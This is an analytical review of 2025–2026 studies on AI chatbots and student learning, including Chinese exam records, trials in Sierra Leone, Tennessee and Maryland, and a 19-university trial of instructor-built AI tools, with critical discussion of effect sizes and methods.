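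Teachers can also teach reasoning directly and let students use AI as they like. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan, working with OpenAI, tried this with more than 1,000 students. They randomized both access to ChatGPT and an exercise in causal reasoning, the kind a student needs to judge whether a curfew caused a fall in crime. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made the students' work better and more coherent, and that the exercise separately led to what OpenAI describes as broader thinking.

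OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so it stood to gain from the first result, but it had less to gain from finding that students benefit from a lesson that doesn't need its product. Of all the results in these experiments, the second comes closest to showing that teaching can improve students' thinking when AI is available. However, it measures students' work on only one assignment, and students who follow a reasoning exercise may not ask the same questions unprompted a month later.

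## Exam results and trials from real courses

Most experiments on AI and learning last minutes or hours, which is too short to show whether small losses add up. Exam records can cover years, and trials in real courses usually last a term or more. One set of exam records from China shows the largest reported losses, while the trials' results range from a clear gain to a clear loss.

### Exam records from a Chinese county

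In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The students take closed-book exams every month and submit weekly homework on a platform that records when they open and finish it. The county's education bureau supplied 30 months of scores, but only from each student's current school, so only students in grades 9 and 12 had records for the whole period.

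In late June 2025, the bureau asked the students whether they used generative AI and in which month they had started. About 80% used it, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

The researchers compared how each group's scores changed over time. For example, if some students started using AI in March and their classmates never did, the researchers would compare how much each group's scores changed from before March to after.

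| | February exam | September exam | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI in March | 71 | 62 | −9 |
| Never used AI | 70 | 73 | +3 |

The users' scores fell by 9 points, but the September exam was apparently easier, since their classmates' scores rose by 3. Without AI, the users would presumably have gained 3 points too, so the estimated effect is −9 − 3 = −12 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally and any fixed gap between them. It gives the wrong answer if the users also changed in some other way around March, such as by losing interest in school.

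Strömberg and colleagues used students who had still not started using AI by June 2025 as the comparison group. Adding students who had not started yet but later did made almost no difference to the results. The table gives the results as a percentage of the average among students not yet using AI.

| Outcome | Full effect | Average over all users, including recent starters |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | +11% |
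| Time per homework assignment | −19 minutes (30%) | −12 minutes |
| Monthly exams | −20% | −13% |
| College entrance exam | −18% | −7% |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | −7% |

For homework and monthly exams, the full effect is the average from six to ten months after a student started using AI. For the entrance exams, the full effect applies only to students who had used AI for at least two years. The 18% and 24% losses are therefore not typical of the county's AI users, whose average loss was 7%. Entrance exams cover several years of material, so a student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of it without AI.

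Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5% on the monthly exams, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. The third of students with the best scores in September 2022 lost more (24%) than the weakest third (16%).

### Students who finished their homework quickly

Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for a homework assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished faster than that. They got high homework scores and very low exam scores, as one would expect if a chatbot did the homework.

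The other 19% spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment. They scored about as well on exams as non-users who spent the same time, and better on homework. Their exam scores before they started using AI had been close to average, so they were not simply the best students.

This fits the distinction between tutoring use and delegating use, but Strömberg and colleagues inferred delegation from how quickly students worked and did not see what they typed. Students also chose how long to work, so those who kept spending an hour on homework after getting a chatbot may have had stricter parents, and might have done well however they used it. Even the students who kept up their homework time did no better on exams than students without AI, so there is no sign that chatbots helped them learn.

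Students saved only two to three hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time, while exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an unusually effective form of study, and that students who delegated it probably delegated other schoolwork too.

### Problems with the dates

The results depend on students remembering correctly when they started using AI, in some cases almost three years earlier. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for the app, but nobody checked the answers. If many students had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started to fall before those dates, but the scores didn't. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to develop more slowly.

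The earliest dates are harder to explain. One group of students said they started using AI in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. By early 2023, the estimated loss among students who had started five months earlier was about 25%, the largest of the whole period. OpenAI's models were not available in mainland China, and Doubao didn't launch until August 2023. Strömberg and colleagues note that some students used VPNs to get around the block. But according to school records, about three-quarters of the families had incomes below 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) a month, and few children from such families are likely to have used chatbots that early.

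Scores should not have dropped soon after those dates if the dates are wrong, but if they are right, it isn't clear which tool could have caused such a large drop. The same problem affects the 18% and 24% losses on the entrance exams, because anyone who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started before Doubao existed.

### Why students started, and other checks

AI use grew faster in September 2024 and January 2025, around the time DeepSeek released new models. New tools probably explain some of the timing, but not why one student started and her classmate didn't. A student who has stopped caring about school might get a chatbot to do his homework, but his exam scores would have fallen even without it.

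Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls this large almost never happened without AI. Only five students not using AI had their average drop by more than 20% over six months. Before future users started using AI, their scores were also almost the same as those of students who never used it, and followed the same trend. These checks make a sudden loss of interest an unlikely explanation for most of the result. But serious illness or a crisis at home can also lower a teenager's scores, so five is a surprisingly low number for a county this size. An independent team should examine the raw data.

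To check whether teachers had changed their exams in response to AI, the researchers also looked at county-wide exams, which are the same in every school. The loss on those exams was 23%. Having more AI users in a class didn't noticeably affect the scores of classmates who never used AI.

Losses were largest in subjects such as politics and geography, averaging 27%, compared with 22% in math and science, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. This is puzzling because 66% of students reported using AI for math, but only 30% to 40% did for subjects such as politics. If AI lowered students' politics scores only when they used it for politics, those students would have had to lose more than half their marks for the average loss to be that large. Perhaps students who delegate work to AI in one subject stop working in others, or the survey missed much of their AI use.

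### Is a loss of 1.4 SD plausible?

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. The SD figure is so large partly because it is based on each student's average over seven to nine subjects. Most students are better at some subjects than others, so these averages vary less between students than scores in a single subject do. For math alone, the fall was 0.84 SD.

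Even 0.84 SD is very large for education research. The table's figures for school programs and active learning come from Li and colleagues. In active learning, college students work on problems in class instead of only listening. The tutoring figure comes from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

| What changed | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| School program tested in a randomized experiment (median) | +0.10 SD |
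| Tutoring | +0.3 SD |
| Active learning in college science and math | +0.47 SD |
| Plain chatbot during math practice, Turkish experiment | −0.19 SD |
| AI use, Chinese monthly math exams | −0.84 SD |

In standard deviations, the Chinese loss in math is more than four times as large as the loss in the Turkish experiment. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their result is close to the Turkish loss of 17%, but this holds only in percentages, and the Turkish percentage is high partly because the average score there was low.

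The study is reasonable evidence that teenagers who delegate their homework learn less, but its estimates of how much less are not reliable enough to use. A loss that builds up over six months could well be larger than one from a few practice sessions. Still, it is hard to believe that students who spend 35 hours a week in class lose nearly three times as much from doing homework with a chatbot as they would gain from a good tutor.

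### Gemini in Sierra Leone

In 2026, researchers published several trials of AI tutors that lasted for weeks or longer. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports one with 1,763 students in 48 math classrooms in Sierra Leone. The students were in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools in Port Loko District. For eight weeks, Google asked teachers in 24 of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a feature of its Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons. The other 24 classrooms continued with their regular lessons, according to Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*.

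Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher in math. The published figures imply a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, but it had registered its study plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

The gain is an average over all students in the Gemini classrooms, although only 69% of them used Guided Learning. Because the comparison was with ordinary lessons, the trial can't show how much of the gain required a chatbot. Math practice software without a chatbot typically raises scores by 0.05 to 0.20 SD, according to Oreopoulos and Low.

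### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran their trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. The students were behind in math and attended daily remedial sessions in small groups. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor gives hints and questions instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, a mix of teacher-led practice, worksheets and, in most schools, math software without an AI tutor.

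The students with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 SD more per school year, and 0.08 SD more in the second year. The first figure is small enough that chance could explain it. Some students left the remedial program during the year because their math had improved. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that participating for the full second year was worth 0.14 SD. Khan Academy's founder prefers this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

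Even 0.14 SD is about what earlier studies would predict for the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without the chatbot. The way students used Khanmigo may explain why it added so little. Although 96% tried it, the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages such as "idk."

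Speaking about using Khanmigo as a good tutor, Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, "The issue is that most students don't use it that way." A tutor that withholds answers can't do students' work for them, but students still have to ask it questions to get any help.

### A course assistant at the University of Maryland

The trial with the worst result involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported it in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. (Jing Liu is not the Liu who led the fraction experiments.) According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the university's provost, who co-wrote the paper, had asked for a study before giving the tutor to all 40,000 students.

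The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the assistant to their course websites. The other 15 taught without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor had selected.

Where instructors taught the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the sections with the assistant. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 SD, which could more easily be due to chance. The abstract of the October version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the 0.37 SD figure for grades. Recorded participation, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 SD.

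But hardly anyone used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had access ever tried it, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the whole loss came from those students, they would have lost an average of

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

That would push an average student into the bottom 1% of the class, often after a single conversation with a chatbot. Bartanen, a professor of education, argues that this alone is reason to dismiss the result.

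The assistant might have affected students who never opened it. Instructors who offered an official chatbot may have signaled that AI was welcome, and students may have turned to ChatGPT instead. A simpler explanation is chance differences between instructors. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few who graded strictly or required fewer online discussions could produce a large gap.

The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor changed the setting, and only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of the term. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in fewer than 1%.

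### Tools that instructors designed themselves

Li and colleagues found the opposite when they let instructors at 19 universities build AI tools for their own classes. They randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or one term later, then compared how each class's exam scores had changed from earlier terms, when the same instructor taught the same course without the tools. This accounts for some instructors grading more strictly than others, as long as each instructor's strictness doesn't change over time.

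Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (SD) more in the classes with AI tools when the researchers analyzed individual students, and by 0.26 SD more when they analyzed class averages. The second figure is more reliable because the first analysis leaves out students in the AI classes who didn't agree to share their data, and they may have been weaker. The plausible range for the second figure is 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the gain could be very small.

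All the exams in this analysis were supervised and in person. Li and colleagues left out ten classes where students might have used AI during exams. They had not planned this exclusion in advance, but it was sensible.

Li and colleagues credit the gain to letting instructors design tools for their own students. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer, whereas the Maryland assistant usually just answered. That, chance, and the different measures may each explain some of the difference between the two trials. The 19-university trial is stronger because it used supervised exams and compared each class with its own past. But its instructors had volunteered to design AI tools, and the gain might be smaller if a college required all instructors to do it.

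In both college trials, students in the comparison classes could still use ChatGPT at home, so the trials measured the effect of adding another tool rather than comparing AI with no AI.

### What exams show about critical thinking

None of these studies used a test designed to measure critical thinking. Exams can partly substitute for one, depending on the questions. On a history exam, a student can explain from memory why the Eighteenth Amendment passed. If she is given two accounts of how much people drank during Prohibition and has to decide which is more believable, she must weigh evidence, although she also needs to know some history to answer well.

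The Chinese monthly exams are mostly like the first question. Strömberg and colleagues write that they test recent material and often resemble the homework or textbook examples. The entrance exams require more reasoning. A math problem may combine algebra and geometry and leave students to work out which method to use. The loss on the entrance exams is therefore better evidence of weaker reasoning within a subject, but its dates are also the most doubtful of any of the results.

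The supervised exams in the 19-university trial covered subjects such as statistics, forecasting and decision analysis. Statistics students learn to judge whether data support a conclusion, so a higher score may reflect some critical thinking, but it may also mean only that more students remembered a formula.

Course grades are a weaker measure because they often include homework and participation. A Maryland student who skipped three online discussions could get a lower grade without knowing less or reasoning worse. Another could get a higher grade by having a chatbot write her homework.

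A fall in exam scores is stronger evidence of a decline in critical thinking if critical thinking is tied to knowledge of a subject, as Kirschner and Willingham hold. If it is a general skill, as Halpern holds, a student's geography score could fall because she forgot some facts, while her ability to spot a weak argument stayed the same.

### From schools to colleges

In the Chinese study, students in grades 7 to 9 lost more on monthly exams (24%) than those in grades 10 to 12 (17%). Teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and stricter limits on AI. Supervision usually drops sharply when students start college, so these results don't justify expecting even smaller losses there.

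College students also do more of their learning outside class. The Chinese students spent 35 hours a week in class and seven to nine on their main homework. An American college student may have only 15 hours of class and is expected to do most of her work outside it. If she delegates that work to AI, she misses a larger share of her practice. But she chose her field and may care more about learning it.

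The Sierra Leone result is even harder to apply to American colleges, because an American undergraduate who already has ChatGPT on her phone has less to gain from Gemini in class. The Tennessee finding that students rarely ask a tutor for help seems more likely to apply, because the same thing happened at Maryland with older students and a different tool.
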